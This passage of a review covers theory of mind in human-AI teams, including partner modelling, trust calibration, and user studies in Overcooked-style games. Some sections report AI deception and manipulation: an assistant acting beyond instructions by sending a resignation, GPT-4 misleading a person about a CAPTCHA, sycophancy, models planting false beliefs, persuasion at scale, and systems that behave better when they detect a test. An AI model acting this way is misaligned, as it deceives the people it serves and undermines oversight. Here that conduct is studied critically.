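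A signal is useful only if the partner is watching. In simulations, Belief-AI averaged 0.77 points with a partner who inferred its goal, compared with 0.66 for Behavior-AI. With a partner who ignored what the agent was doing, Belief-AI averaged 0.58 and Behavior-AI averaged 0.63. A nurse reading a patient's chart won't see which way the robot has turned, so a robot that relies on her reaction may do worse than one that works around her.

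People are not very good at reading intentions from movement. In a study by Yu and colleagues, people saw part of another player's path and judged which of two goals the player was heading for. They were right only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers' model of beliefs agreed with people's answers 58% of the time, also only slightly better than chance. Belief-AI may still have helped because it learned to make moves that were unusually easy to interpret, so that even weak inference was enough.

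### Doing without a partner model

Teams can often coordinate without anyone working out what a partner believes. Fixed roles, shared conventions and plain requests can each replace much of that reasoning, and they are usually easier to build.

With fixed roles, each member knows who does each job. If only nurses may move dressing kits, the robot can't create a false belief about where one is. In the office game, either player could sometimes answer the doorbell, and teams missed some deliveries as a result. Participants wanted the agent always to answer it so that they could stop thinking about it. A fixed role would have allowed this without a partner model. Fixed roles fail when the member responsible is unavailable or overloaded, because someone else then has to notice and step in.

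Conventions work because the team has a shared mental model, which in research on human teams means that members have similar pictures of the task and of how everyone will do their part. For instance, nurses who all put opened boxes at the front of a shelf don't need to ask which box to use first. Westby and Riedl argue that teams do better the more closely their mental models align, because members' messages become less surprising. But aligned models can still be wrong, as when the nurse and the robot both believe that the kit is in cabinet A and it is in cabinet B. Members also don't all need the same information if they know whom to ask for it.

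An agent joining a team won't know its conventions, but it can prepare for several. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played Overcooked with four agents in a ring-shaped kitchen. Only the agent trained with a varied set of conventions scored higher on average than an expert human partner. The convention produced by self-play was the best match in half of the situations where the convention mattered, and a different one was the best match in the rest. Such an agent may learn to recognise which convention its partner is following. This is a limited kind of partner modelling that doesn't require representing what the partner believes.

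In Yu and colleagues' main experiment, an agent trained only with varied artificial partners did not perform significantly differently from Behavior-AI, even though Behavior-AI had learned from human data. Both did worse than Belief-AI. A model of how people usually move may therefore add little to varied training, while a model of how they interpret the agent can still help.

Conventions fail in situations they don't cover. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) tested agents with one another in 100 new Overcooked kitchens. Agents trained in a single kitchen failed in the new ones, even if they had trained with many different partners. Agents trained with both varied partners and varied kitchens did best. The paper also reports that this method did better than five others in games with 73 people, but those games took place in two of the standard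 kitchens, so they provide little evidence of how people and agents would coordinate somewhere new.

Plain requests are the simplest substitute for modelling a partner. The office agent that only followed commands helped its team score 206, not far below the adaptive agent's 220. But people had to give it many more commands, and they said they wanted it to take more initiative. Giving commands also takes attention, which a nurse may not have to spare during an emergency.

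Relying on requests also fails when a person doesn't know that she needs to ask. The nurse who believes the kit is in cabinet A has no reason to ask the robot where it is. The robot could solve this without modelling her by announcing everything it moves. This is a good policy on a quiet ward, where an announcement takes little time and is likely to be useful. But if the robot makes fifty moves in a shift and only two of them would send her to the wrong cabinet, she would spend 250 seconds listening to announcements to save 120. If the robot could tell which two mattered, she would save the same 120 seconds by listening for only ten.

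## What trust in an AI partner is, and whether modelling people earns it

A robot that announces only the moves that matter gives the nurse much less to listen to, but she then has to take its silence to mean that nothing important has changed. If it has misjudged what she knows, she will walk to an empty cabinet without checking the screen.

### Trust and reliance

A nurse trusts the robot if she willingly depends on it despite that risk. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does, whether or not one can monitor or control that party, and this definition is very widely used. If the nurse knew exactly what the robot would do, she would not need to trust it.

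Reliance is the act of depending on a system, whatever one's attitude to it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, explain why trust and reliance do not always match. They treat trust as an attitude that leads to an intention and then perhaps to an action, but workload, lack of time and self-confidence also affect what people do. The nurse may trust the robot but fetch the kit herself because she is standing next to the cabinet. She may also distrust the robot but rely on it because only it can open the locked store. In both cases, how often she uses the robot would be a misleading measure of her trust.

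Mayer and colleagues also separate trust from cooperation and from predictability. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts if a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. A boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news is predictable, but that predictability makes people less willing to bring him any.

### What makes a partner trustworthy

Trustworthiness is a quality of the partner, while trust is an attitude of the person who depends on it. A colleague's story about a lost kit can quickly lower the nurse's trust, even though the robot is as trustworthy as before. People also differ in how readily they trust anyone, which Mayer and colleagues call propensity to trust, so two nurses may start out trusting the same robot to different degrees.

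Mayer and colleagues base a person's trustworthiness on ability, benevolence and integrity. Lee and See use performance, process and purpose to describe what a person needs to know about an automatic system. The two sets roughly correspond.

| In a person | In an automatic system | What the nurse might ask about the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ability: having the skills for the task | Performance: what the system does and how well | Does it bring the right kit? |
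| Integrity: keeping to principles one accepts | Process: how the system works | Does it choose what to move by rules that make sense on a ward? |
| Benevolence: wanting to do one good | Purpose: why its designers built it | Did they build it to help her, or to sell more dressings? |

Benevolence and purpose, in the last row, match least closely. A colleague's benevolence is her own, but people gave the robot its purpose, and it can serve a good purpose without wanting anything.

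Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust*, add that an AI's trustworthiness can depend on who is trusting it. For example, a robot that holds back expensive dressings to save money may serve the hospital's finance manager well but the nurse badly.

### Knowing where the system fails

Lee and See describe what happens when trust is poorly calibrated, meaning that it doesn't match what a system can do. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

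To trust a system appropriately, a person needs to know more than its average accuracy. Suppose an AI system advises a nurse on which dressing suits a wound, and 70% of cases are routine. The system is right in 95% of routine cases and 50% of unusual ones, while the nurse is right in 75% of each.

| What the nurse does | Calculation | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Never follows the AI | 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 75% | 75% |
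| Follows it in 70% of cases, chosen at random | 0.7 × 81.5% + 0.3 × 75% | about 79.6% |
| Always follows it | 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 50% | 81.5% |
| Follows it only in routine cases | 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 75% | 89% |

A nurse who knows only the overall accuracy rates, 81.5% for the AI and 75% for herself, will follow its advice every time. If she also knows where it fails, her accuracy rises by another 7.5 percentage points. How often she follows the advice matters much less than knowing when to follow it. A nurse who follows it in a random 70% of cases relies on it as much as one who follows it only in routine cases, but her accuracy is more than nine points lower.

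The first nurse's trust lacks what Lee and See call resolution and specificity. Trust has poor resolution if large differences in a system's capability lead to only small differences in how much a person trusts it. It has low specificity if the person trusts or distrusts the system as a whole, without distinguishing between its functions or between occasions.

She also has to recognise which kind of case she is facing. If she sorts 80% of cases correctly, she and the AI together are right 84.7% of the time. If she sorts fewer than about 65% correctly, she would do better to follow the AI every time.

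Calibration can also make no difference. If the nurse were right in 95% of routine cases and 50% of unusual ones, just like the AI, every strategy in the table would give 81.5%. The National Academies review makes this point about people and machines whose performance is highly correlated. It adds that it can be sensible to rely on a system that does a task worse than a person if this frees the person for something more important. The nurse might let the robot count gloves, even if it sometimes miscounts, so that she can stay with a patient.

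### Whether trust requires good will

Some philosophers would say that the nurse can't trust the robot, only rely on it. In 1986, Annette Baier argued that trusting someone means depending on their good will, not just on their habits. Her example was Immanuel Kant, whose daily routine was so regular that his neighbours could use it as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. Likewise, on this view, the nurse can rely on the robot, but it has no good will towards her and can't betray her.

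A related objection is that a robot can't answer for its failures, which was also a reason not to call it a teammate. A colleague who fails to move a kit can explain himself, apologise or accept the blame. A robot can produce the words of an apology, but it has nothing to lose by being at fault.

One reply is that trust, as defined here, requires only a willingness to depend on another when something is at stake. Lee and See define it broadly enough to include automation because people's attitudes towards a system influence whether they use it when it is too complicated to understand completely. "Trust" is a natural name for such an attitude. Mayer and colleagues' definition is a borderline case, because it applies to a party whom the truster perceives as acting with volition. In their sense, a nurse can trust the robot only if she thinks it has intentions, whether or not it does.

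This reply settles how to use the word, but Baier could accept it and still say that something important is missing. A better reply is that people can answer for what the robot does. Tielman and colleagues describe contractual trust, the belief that a system will keep to a specific agreement, such as recording every move it makes. With an AI system, the developer is the one obliged to honour the agreement. If the robot loses a kit, the nurse can't sensibly resent the robot, but she can demand an explanation from the company that built it or the hospital that bought it.

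This answers the worry about answerability fairly well when the agreement is clear and someone can enforce it. It works less well when a system does something its developers neither intended nor foresaw, because they may reasonably deny having promised anything about it. The worry about good will also remains, in a different form. The nurse doesn't need the robot to care about her, but she needs to know whose interests it serves, and the developer's good will towards her may matter as much as a colleague's would.

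### From being understood to trusting

Many people think that an AI system with a theory of mind would be easier to trust. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. The system understands what I believe and what I need.
2. It therefore acts more helpfully.
3. It is also more predictable to me, because I can expect it to do what helps.
4. So it is reasonable for me to trust it.

Whether people do in fact trust such systems more is a separate, empirical question. The argument is about whether they should.

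An AI that understands its partner is often better able to help. The robot can't warn the nurse about her mistake unless it can tell when she is mistaken. But in earlier experiments, some models predicted a partner well and then played badly, so understanding doesn't guarantee help. Gurney also describes AI coaches that helped without needing much understanding. DARPA, the American defence research agency, funded these coaches, which had abilities like theory of mind, to support search and rescue teams. The teams could do very well at the tasks without much social interaction, so the coaches' modelling was largely redundant, but the coaches still made valuable contributions.

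A system can also misunderstand people, and the more freely it acts on its guesses about them, the more harm a wrong guess can do. Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, imagines a user who complains about her boss to an assistant that can send email. She wants help asking for clarification about a project, but the assistant sends her resignation. An assistant with no model of her wishes would have waited for an instruction. Street also points out that people's thoughts and feelings change quickly, so a system that has correctly adapted to them may soon be wrong.

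The claim about predictability is weaker still. A robot that announces every move is easy to predict. When a robot speaks only if it thinks the nurse doesn't know about a move, its silence could mean that nothing has moved or that it believes she already knows. To interpret the silence, she needs to know what the robot thinks she has seen. The robot may also treat two nurses differently on the same day, so neither can learn much about it from the other.

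Modelling a partner makes a system easier to predict when the system uses its model for that purpose, as the agent in the grid game did by choosing moves that made its goal obvious. But the National Academies committee warns that when an AI system acts on information people don't have, they may distrust it even if it performs well. If the robot passes the nurse who called it and goes to an emergency two rooms away, she may conclude that it ignores her.

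If a system is both helpful and predictable, the nurse has good evidence of its ability in the kinds of situation she has seen. She has much less evidence of its purpose, because its owner's interests and hers may never have conflicted. For example, everyone benefits when the robot finds the kit quickly. If the supplier of the dressings also runs the robot, she most needs to know how it behaves when a competitor's dressing is best for the patient.

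### The same ability in the wrong hands

The main objection to the argument is that understanding someone also helps a system manipulate her, whether the system itself acts to that end or its owner intends it. The system can deceive the nurse more easily if it models what she already believes, and flatter her more easily if it models what she would like to hear.

Street cites a similar finding in children: those who led the bullying had a better theory of mind than their followers, their victims and the children who defended the victims. This suggests that a good theory of mind does not make people kind.

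Street describes both uses in language models. A model that infers what a user means by "help me file my tax return" could find her an adviser, help her complete the form or teach her how taxes work, whichever she wants. It could also pitch an explanation at her level of understanding. However, a model can use the same estimate of her knowledge to judge which errors or deceptions she would miss. Street cites evidence that some models give less accurate answers to users who seem less able to evaluate them. She also recalls that GPT-4 convinced a person that it was someone with a visual impairment, so that the person would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs.

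Models can learn to flatter without anyone planning it, because developers commonly train them on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. Street gives the example of a voter who wants to choose the best candidate for her community but prefers answers that don't challenge her political biases. A model that is good at predicting what will please her can get high ratings from her in every conversation, even if its answers lead her to choose a worse candidate.

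*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) also raises the concern that an agent with a better theory of mind than the average person could give its user a powerful advantage over people who don't use it. In a negotiation, for example, the user may have good reason to trust the agent even though the other side has no reason to.

Both kinds of system can make a person feel understood, which makes it hard for her to tell which kind she is talking to. Suppose a customer thinks there is an 80% chance that a pharmacy's assistant is there to serve her and a 20% chance that its job is to sell her the most expensive brand. The assistant remembers her worries and responds to them tactfully. If 90% of assistants of each kind would do this, Bayes' rule leaves her estimate that it is there to serve her at 80%. If 95% of the selling assistants would do it, but still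 90% of those there to serve her, her estimate should fall to about 79%.

Now suppose the assistant tells her that a cheaper product is just as good. If 90% of honest assistants would say so but only 20% of selling assistants would, her estimate that it is honest should rise to about 95%. The advice is much better evidence than the tact, because a selling assistant has a reason not to give it.

### Models that plan what someone will believe

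*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can deliberately give someone a belief. Six models received goals such as making one character believe that an object is in a certain room when it is somewhere else. The models could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms to control what each one saw, but they could not argue with the characters. For example, to make a nurse believe that a kit is in cabinet A, a model could put it there in front of her, send her out and then move it to cabinet B.

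The ward robot misled her by accident through the same sequence of events. The planning method that lets a robot avoid creating such a false belief would also let it create one on purpose, with only a change of goal.

GPT-5 achieved its goal in 350 of the 440 tasks that involved a false belief (about 80%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 209, and two older, smaller Claude models in almost none. Only GPT-5 did better than the human participants. These were 40 people who had each passed two simple practice tasks and who used a click-and-drag version of the tasks. However, GPT-5's results varied more than theirs between settings, such as a hotel or a military base.

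GPT-5 was also about as good at producing the beliefs as at answering questions about them. It passed the question version of 338 of the 440 tasks, and it succeeded at the action version of 74 tasks whose question version it failed. So GPT-5 showed almost none of the gap here between stating beliefs and acting on them that earlier experiments found in many models.

All the models, and the people, were better at producing true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues consider this a good sign, because it suggests models may be better at honest tasks than at deceptive ones. It is not very reassuring, since false beliefs are harder to produce partly because a planner has to hide things as well as show them, whatever its motives. The difference was also much smaller for GPT-5 than for the other models.

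The experiment shows what models can do when instructed, but it doesn't show that they would try to deceive anyone unprompted. The characters were also unusually easy to manage because they went wherever the model sent them without asking why, whereas a real nurse would probably ask the robot why she should leave the room.

### Persuasion without much mind-reading

Language models are already very good at changing people's minds in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people had text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders, without being told which. On political questions, the AI systems shifted views by about 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than elite debaters who had chosen the topics and prepared for them. In another experiment, persuaders asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save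 the Children. The AI system raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

The evidence suggests that the models won by writing far more, rather than by reading their partners better. They averaged 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. Across the groups of persuaders, human and AI, the average number of claims predicted persuasive success very closely.

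Human persuaders who relied mainly on stories, their partner's values or careful listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts. So persuasive success alone is not evidence of theory of mind. The models may still have adapted to their partners somewhat, since Hackenburg and colleagues did not measure this directly. But removing a model's theory of mind could still leave it very persuasive.

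The study also gives reason to doubt that people can tell when to be suspicious. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). In the donation experiment, people rated the AI system as more empathetic than the canvassers. It had been instructed to raise money by giving people concrete facts about what a donation achieves. The donations were for Save the Children, but the same impression of empathy could help a fraudulent charity raise money.

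The effects mostly faded. Among people the researchers contacted again, usually about ten months later, the AI systems' effect on political views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. These were also single, low-stakes conversations with strangers. An assistant that someone talks to every day has many more chances to influence them, and nobody yet knows how the effects of repeated conversations add up.

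### Telling help from manipulation

People still have good reasons to want systems that understand them. A teacher has to know what a pupil has misunderstood, and a doctor explaining a diagnosis has to know what the patient is afraid of. Even avoiding manipulation takes some theory of mind, because a system has to notice when a true statement has left someone with a false impression. Street adds that a system that recognises when a user intends harm could refuse to help.

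Whether a system gives people true or false beliefs is also not enough to determine whether it manipulates them. Someone who helps plan a surprise party may have to deceive a friend for a week, but few people would call this manipulation. And a sales assistant can mislead a customer with accurate facts by mentioning only those that favour the expensive product.

A more useful test is to look at cases where the person's interests conflict with the owner's. Suppose an assistant that sells dressings corrects 95% of customers' mistakes when the mistake would cost the company a sale, but only 40% when it would earn the company money. If both kinds of mistake are equally easy to spot, poor understanding can't explain the difference, and the assistant is leaving profitable mistakes uncorrected despite noticing them. An assistant that corrected 70% of each kind would be worse at catching mistakes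 that cost the company sales, but the customer would have better reason to trust its purpose.

Another test is whether the method would still work if the person knew about it. The robot's warning about the kit is just as useful to the nurse if she knows the robot tracked what she saw and concluded she was mistaken. Flattery usually stops working once someone realises the system chose its compliments to keep her talking. The surprise party fails this test at first, although the friend will probably be glad about it afterwards. It therefore also helps to ask whether the person would approve once she knew everything.

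Developers can also compare the answers a system gives to an expert and a beginner who ask the same question. Giving the beginner a simpler answer is good teaching, but a less accurate one suggests that the system has adjusted to what the beginner can check.

The nurse can apply few of these tests herself. She sees only her own conversations, and she can't tell which of her mistakes the robot detected and left uncorrected. A hospital, a regulator or the developer can compare thousands of interactions and create cases in which honesty costs the owner money. They would need to make those cases look ordinary, because a system that detects a test may behave better during it than on the ward.

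## What happens when an AI teammate models its human partner

Several experiments with live participants have tested whether a partner model helps a team and whether people think better of a system that has one. In the best known, people felt that an AI agent with a partner model understood them better, but the team scored no higher.

### A kitchen with the partner model switched on and off

*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies mutual theory of mind, in which a person and an AI system each model the other and adjust to what they infer. Participants cooked burgers with an AI agent in a kitchen based on Overcooked. People bring their own theory of mind to the game, so the researchers varied only the agent's.

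The kitchen is a ring with narrow aisles, so the players get in each other's way unless they coordinate. Orders for three kinds of burger keep arriving, each with a time limit. The burgers share ingredients, so a player who sees her partner pick up bread can't tell which burger he is making, and they may both make the same one. A burger earns 15 to 25 points, and a wrong or missed order loses 10. Beef left in the pan too long catches fire, and nobody can use the pan until someone puts the fire out.

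The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024. The model was too slow to choose every step, so ordinary rules handled most of the cooking. Every 25 steps of the 500-step game, the model could add an urgent task, such as putting out a fire.

The theory-of-mind module worked more slowly. Every 75 steps, the language model read the game record and described the person's habits in under 100 words, with advice on how the agent should adjust. In one example, it wrote that the person seemed to put urgent orders first and prepare bread early, and that the agent should match this focus. The agent then used this text to choose tasks and write messages. With the module off, the agent didn't have this text, and everything else stayed the same.

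The researchers analysed the games of 68 people, after excluding 12 others for missing data or passive play. Each person played three games with each version of the agent, knowing only that there were two types in different colours. The researchers divided people into four groups by who could send messages. People who could send messages chose from 11 ready-made ones, mostly requests for an item, and the agent wrote its own in under ten words. The table gives the average of each person's best score.

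| Who could send messages | Module off | Module on |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Only the agent | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Only the person | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Neither | 177.2 | 180.8 |

The module made no significant difference to the scores. Across all 68 people, the average was about 171 points with or without it. Scores varied a lot within each group, so the experiment could have missed a gain of a few points, but that is less than the 15 points earned for even the lowest-scoring burger.

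People agreed more strongly with the statement "I feel the agent understands me" when the module was on, by about a third of a standard deviation. They also agreed more strongly that they understood the agent, though the increase was about half as large. In their comments, most people said they felt understood when the agent complemented what they were doing instead of repeating it. With the module on, the agent's share of the work rose by two percentage points.

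Messages affected the scores more than the module did. Teams did worst when both sides could send messages and best when neither could. Most people who could send messages averaged fewer than one per game and said that sending them got in the way of cooking. Most people who received messages found it hard to pay attention to them, though some used them to avoid a job the agent was already doing. Some also noticed that the agent's messages didn't match its actions.

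### Why the score stayed the same

The module had little to infer. Both players could see the whole kitchen, including every action and timer, so neither could be wrong about where the beef was. The main thing a player couldn't see was which burger the other intended to make. The agent updates its summary of habits every 75 steps, which is probably too slow to show that intention in time.

The summary also could change little about the agent's behavior, because the agent's ordinary rules already made it prepare the order with the least time left. If the agent took the advice to match the person's focus on urgent orders literally, both players could end up cooking the same burger.

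People may also have compensated when the agent lacked the module. Before the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues paired each version with a fixed, rule-based program for ten games. The agent averaged 136 points with the module and 115.5 without it. They describe this as a significant improvement, but scores varied so much that a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in eight even if the module did nothing. If the gain was real, it might disappear with people because they can adapt to the agent in ways a fixed program can't. For example, a person who sees the agent going for the lettuce can start on the beef.

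The choice of measure may also have hidden a benefit. The researchers used each person's best game with each agent so that a few bad games wouldn't distort the results. But if a partner model helps mainly by preventing bad games, for example by avoiding missed orders, it would make little difference to the best games.

### Showing people what the agent thinks they want

An agent can also show a person its model of her, so that she can correct it or act more clearly. Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025) tested this in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* with a game in which a person walks to one of four numbered stations and an agent brings the matching tool. The agent has to work out from her movements which station she is heading for. The team does better the fewer steps it takes, so the best path is both short and easy for the agent to interpret.

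The agent uses a simple form of goal inference. Whenever the person moves away from a station, the agent multiplies that station's probability by 0.05, then rescales all the probabilities so they add up to one. It commits to a station once the probability passes 95%. If only two stations are still plausible, at 50% each, one step away from the first raises the second to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.025), or about 95.2%, which is just enough. While stations are tied, the agent moves in a direction that suits all of them, or waits if there isn't one.

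The researchers analysed data from 279 people in three groups. One group never saw which stations the agent considered possible, another always saw them, and the third could see them by pressing a button. Everyone played four layouts three times each. The agent inferred goals the same way for all three groups, so the experiment tested the value of seeing the agent's beliefs, not of the agent having them.

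Seeing the agent's beliefs made no significant difference to the number of steps, the time people took or how demanding they found the game. Amitai and colleagues nevertheless conclude that it improved how people perceived the collaboration. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because satisfaction ratings didn't differ significantly between the groups either (p = 0.11). It rests on people's written comments. ChatGPT sorted these into themes, and one of the researchers checked the result. In the group that never saw the agent's beliefs, 36% expressed confusion about its behaviour. In the group that always saw them, 49% described deliberately trying to influence it. This suggests the display helped some people understand the agent, but not that they liked working with it more.

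The display may have added little, since a person already knows her own goal and the agent's movements reveal much of what it has inferred. About 65% of people noticed that the agent responded to the direction they walked. Many people without the display also tried to signal their goal early, which is what the display would have encouraged them to do.

Displaying the agent's guess about what its partner wants would be more useful in tasks where the agent could stay wrong for a long time without anyone noticing. For example, a ward robot might conclude that the nurse wants gloves and set off to a distant storeroom. If a screen showed "gloves", she could correct the robot before it left. In the tool game, the person's next few steps usually corrected the agent anyway.

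Amitai and colleagues cite two earlier studies with similar results, one by Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues and one by Le Guillou and colleagues. When machines shared their intentions, people trusted them more, but performance did not improve significantly. Yu and colleagues' agent in the grid game did raise scores, by using its model of what people believed about it to choose clearer movements.

### Advisers for teams of three

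DARPA tested AI advisers with whole teams in its programme Artificial Social Intelligence Supporting Teams (ASIST), which also produced the search and rescue coaches that Gurney describes. The advisers watched teams carry out simulated missions and sent them advice. They were actual AI systems, whereas in much research on human-AI teams a hidden person plays the AI.

Williams, Bendell and colleagues examined how the advisers used theory of mind in their messages in *The Role of Artificial Theory of Mind in Supporting Human-Agent Teaming Interactions*. An adviser could openly attribute a mental state to a player, or use the attribution only as its reason for sending advice. For example, it might tell one player that her teammate doesn't know about a fire, or make the same inference and tell the teammate where the fire is. They conclude that advice based on such attributions can influence team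 outcomes, a modest claim because the influence could be good or bad.

*Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025) analyses a later experiment in which teams of three disposed of bombs under time pressure. An adviser sent them text messages, and they could choose a reply from a list. The experiment produced data from 1,160 trials. The researchers profiled each team by how well its members were likely to do their own jobs and how well they were likely to work together. Teams high in both rated their own teamwork most favourably, and their ratings depended heavily on how well the team had performed.

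Stronger teams rated their adviser more highly, but a team's performance had no significant effect on the rating. The researchers had worried about a result like this because a capable team may approve of an adviser that isn't helping it.

This makes a high rating weak evidence that an adviser is useful. The ratings may still have been right, since an adviser is only one influence on a mission and a team can fail despite good advice. The analysis also can't show what the advisers' models of people contributed, because it compares different kinds of team rather than advisers with and without theory of mind.

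### Robots and more recent language models

According to *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork*, Ruocco and colleagues found in 2021 that a machine's basic theory of mind could help establish trust at first, but that trust tended to level off without richer exchanges. Most experiments last a single session, so they may capture only the early rise in trust. The paper also cites work by Sturgeon and colleagues in which a robot's predictability affected how people judged its mental abilities. An agent could therefore seem to understand people partly because it behaves consistently.

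In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) describe a small experiment in which a person and a robot arm built a structure out of coloured pieces. Each had a picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side, and neither could see the other's picture. It was important for the robot to infer what the person's picture showed, because a piece that looks right from one side can look wrong from the other.

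The robot ran on GPT-5.4 nano, a small language model, and could talk with the person. To infer which of four possible pictures was her goal, the language model predicted what she would do if each one were and compared the prediction with what she had done. This is inverse planning with a language model in place of the explicit calculation. The average probability the robot gave the right picture started at 25% and rose with each of two updates.

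Five graduate students each worked with three versions of the robot. One had the partner model, and one was identical except that it did not estimate the person's mental picture. The third used a policy learned by practising with another program. The students filled in a questionnaire on trust in robots after each version.

| Version | Average steps | Completed the task | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
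| Language model with partner model | 5.2 | 5 of 5 | 84.9 |
| Language model without partner model | 6.4 | 5 of 5 | 81.1 |
| Policy learned by practice with a program | 10.2 | 1 of 5 | 57.1 |

The version with the partner model was best on every measure, but it beat the version without one by only six steps in total across five people. Mangalindan and colleagues report no significance tests, and one unusually good or bad game could explain the whole difference. Trust differed much more between the robots that could do the job with a person and the one that couldn't. Average trust was 68.6 before the experiment and fell after people worked with the learned policy. That policy had completed every simulated game with a partner of its own kind, in five steps on average, but four of the five people gave up on it in frustration.

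People don't always notice when a model gets better at theory of mind. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to improve theory of mind in two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. Some used prompts, such as asking the model to take the user's perspective, and others used further training. All raised the models' scores on existing theory-of-mind tests.

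The researchers then had 100 people discuss a personal problem, such as a job crisis or pressure at university, with versions of one of the models. In each of three rounds, people ranked anonymous replies from the original model and the modified ones, and the conversation continued from the reply they liked best. The four versions of GPT-4o had average ranks between 2.43 and 2.56, where random ranking would give 2.5. The five versions of Llama also ranked close together, and people showed no significant preference among the versions of either model.

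People should find it easier to detect a difference when they compare replies side by side, so this is fairly strong evidence that these techniques made little difference to users. However, people may have disagreed because they wanted different things from the conversation. In simulated counselling conversations, several of the techniques significantly improved ratings for qualities such as empathy and listening, but Gong and colleagues suggest the gains were too small for people to notice. None of the techniques significantly improved results in simulated mathematics, coding or document editing.

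### Weak agents, or too little to infer

The agents may have been too weak to make good use of a partner model, which would explain why perceptions improved but scores didn't. This is plausible for the burger kitchen, where people reported that the agent made obvious mistakes, such as neglecting urgent orders. Knowing a partner's habits doesn't help much if the agent makes mistakes like these. None of these experiments used one of the strongest models of 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success at choosing the same word as its partner suggests that a stronger model might turn more of its inferences into good decisions.

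Agent weakness explains the results of the tool game less well. The agent had the same ability in all three groups, and it usually worked out the right station from the person's path. A better agent would have made the display even less necessary.

The tasks better explain both results. In the kitchen, almost everything was visible, and in the tool game, a few steps revealed the one hidden thing. The partner model looked more useful in the construction task, where each side had a private goal, though five people are too few to be sure. Yu and colleagues' much larger experiment also had hidden goals.

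Even a useful partner model may have little effect on a total score if it is rarely needed. Suppose again that two of the ward robot's moves in an eight-hour shift would send the nurse to the wrong cabinet. If the robot has an 80% chance of catching each mistake, and each warning saves her 55 seconds, net of the time she spends listening to it, she gains an average of 2 × 0.8 × 55 = 88 seconds. That is about 0.3% of her shift, which a hospital would struggle to detect in her overall output. But she may well remember that the robot stopped her from walking to the wrong cabinet. Her better opinion of it would then be accurate, even though the total score is too crude to show the help she received.

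Researchers could test this by changing how much each player can see. For instance, they could put a wall across the burger kitchen, so each player sees only half, and run the games with the module on and off. If the module didn't help because there was little to infer, it should raise scores more with the wall than without it. If it didn't help because the agent was too weak, the wall would make the game harder and the module still wouldn't help.

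### Whose trust, and in what

Some of the gap also comes from what the questionnaires measured, since feeling understood is different from trust. Little was at stake in the kitchen, where the best players earned a bonus of at most 15 yuan. A person could feel understood by the agent and still not trust a similar one to prepare her medicine.

People may also answer from a general impression instead of considering each question separately. At the end of the kitchen experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked participants which agent understood people better, which they understood better, which they worked better with and which they preferred. Most participants chose the same agent all four times. One agent may have been better in every way, but participants who simply liked one agent more would also choose it every time.

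Even when researchers measure trust, it isn't always clear who is trusting whom or what. In *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) read 86 papers on human-AI teaming to see what kind of evidence each provides. They distinguish trust in the AI system, trust between human teammates, trust in the mixed team and trust in the organisation that uses the system, and evidence of one kind can't substitute for evidence of another.

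Of these papers, 27 studied one person with one AI system, and 14 of the 27 described their outcomes in terms such as teamwork or coordination. Only 20 of the 86 specified who could see the AI system's output. Shi and colleagues chose papers from areas where such confusion was likely to matter, so these aren't rates for the whole field. They also counted the terms that papers used, which may differ from what the papers measured. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 papers into five types of team and similarly question whether findings from one type apply to another.

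The kitchen, the tool game, the construction task and the counselling conversations each involved one person and one AI system, so they can show what a person thinks of the system but not how it affects trust between colleagues. On a ward, a nurse may trust the robot more because it notices her mistakes, but trust the hospital less when she learns that the robot reports them to her manager. Her colleagues may also trust her less if the robot shows on a shared screen that she has forgotten where a kit is.

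To test whether a partner model leads to calibrated trust, researchers would need to vary the model and the robot's reliability separately. Nurses could work with two robots that model them and two that don't, with one reliable and one unreliable robot in each pair. The researchers would record how often nurses check each robot's work when a mistake would have consequences for them. If nurses check the unreliable robot less often when it models them, even though it makes just as many mistakes, then feeling understood has led them to trust it too much.

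## How people model AI systems, and where they go wrong

People trying to understand an AI system build a mental model of what it can do, and they may also attribute a mind to it. Mind attribution means treating a system as having beliefs, intentions or feelings, whether or not it has them. Either can happen without the other. A nurse may know that a delivery robot is slow on ramps and mixes up two glove sizes without attributing a mind to it, while a visitor who has no idea what it can carry may say that it "wants" to get past him.

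### Whether people really attribute minds to machines

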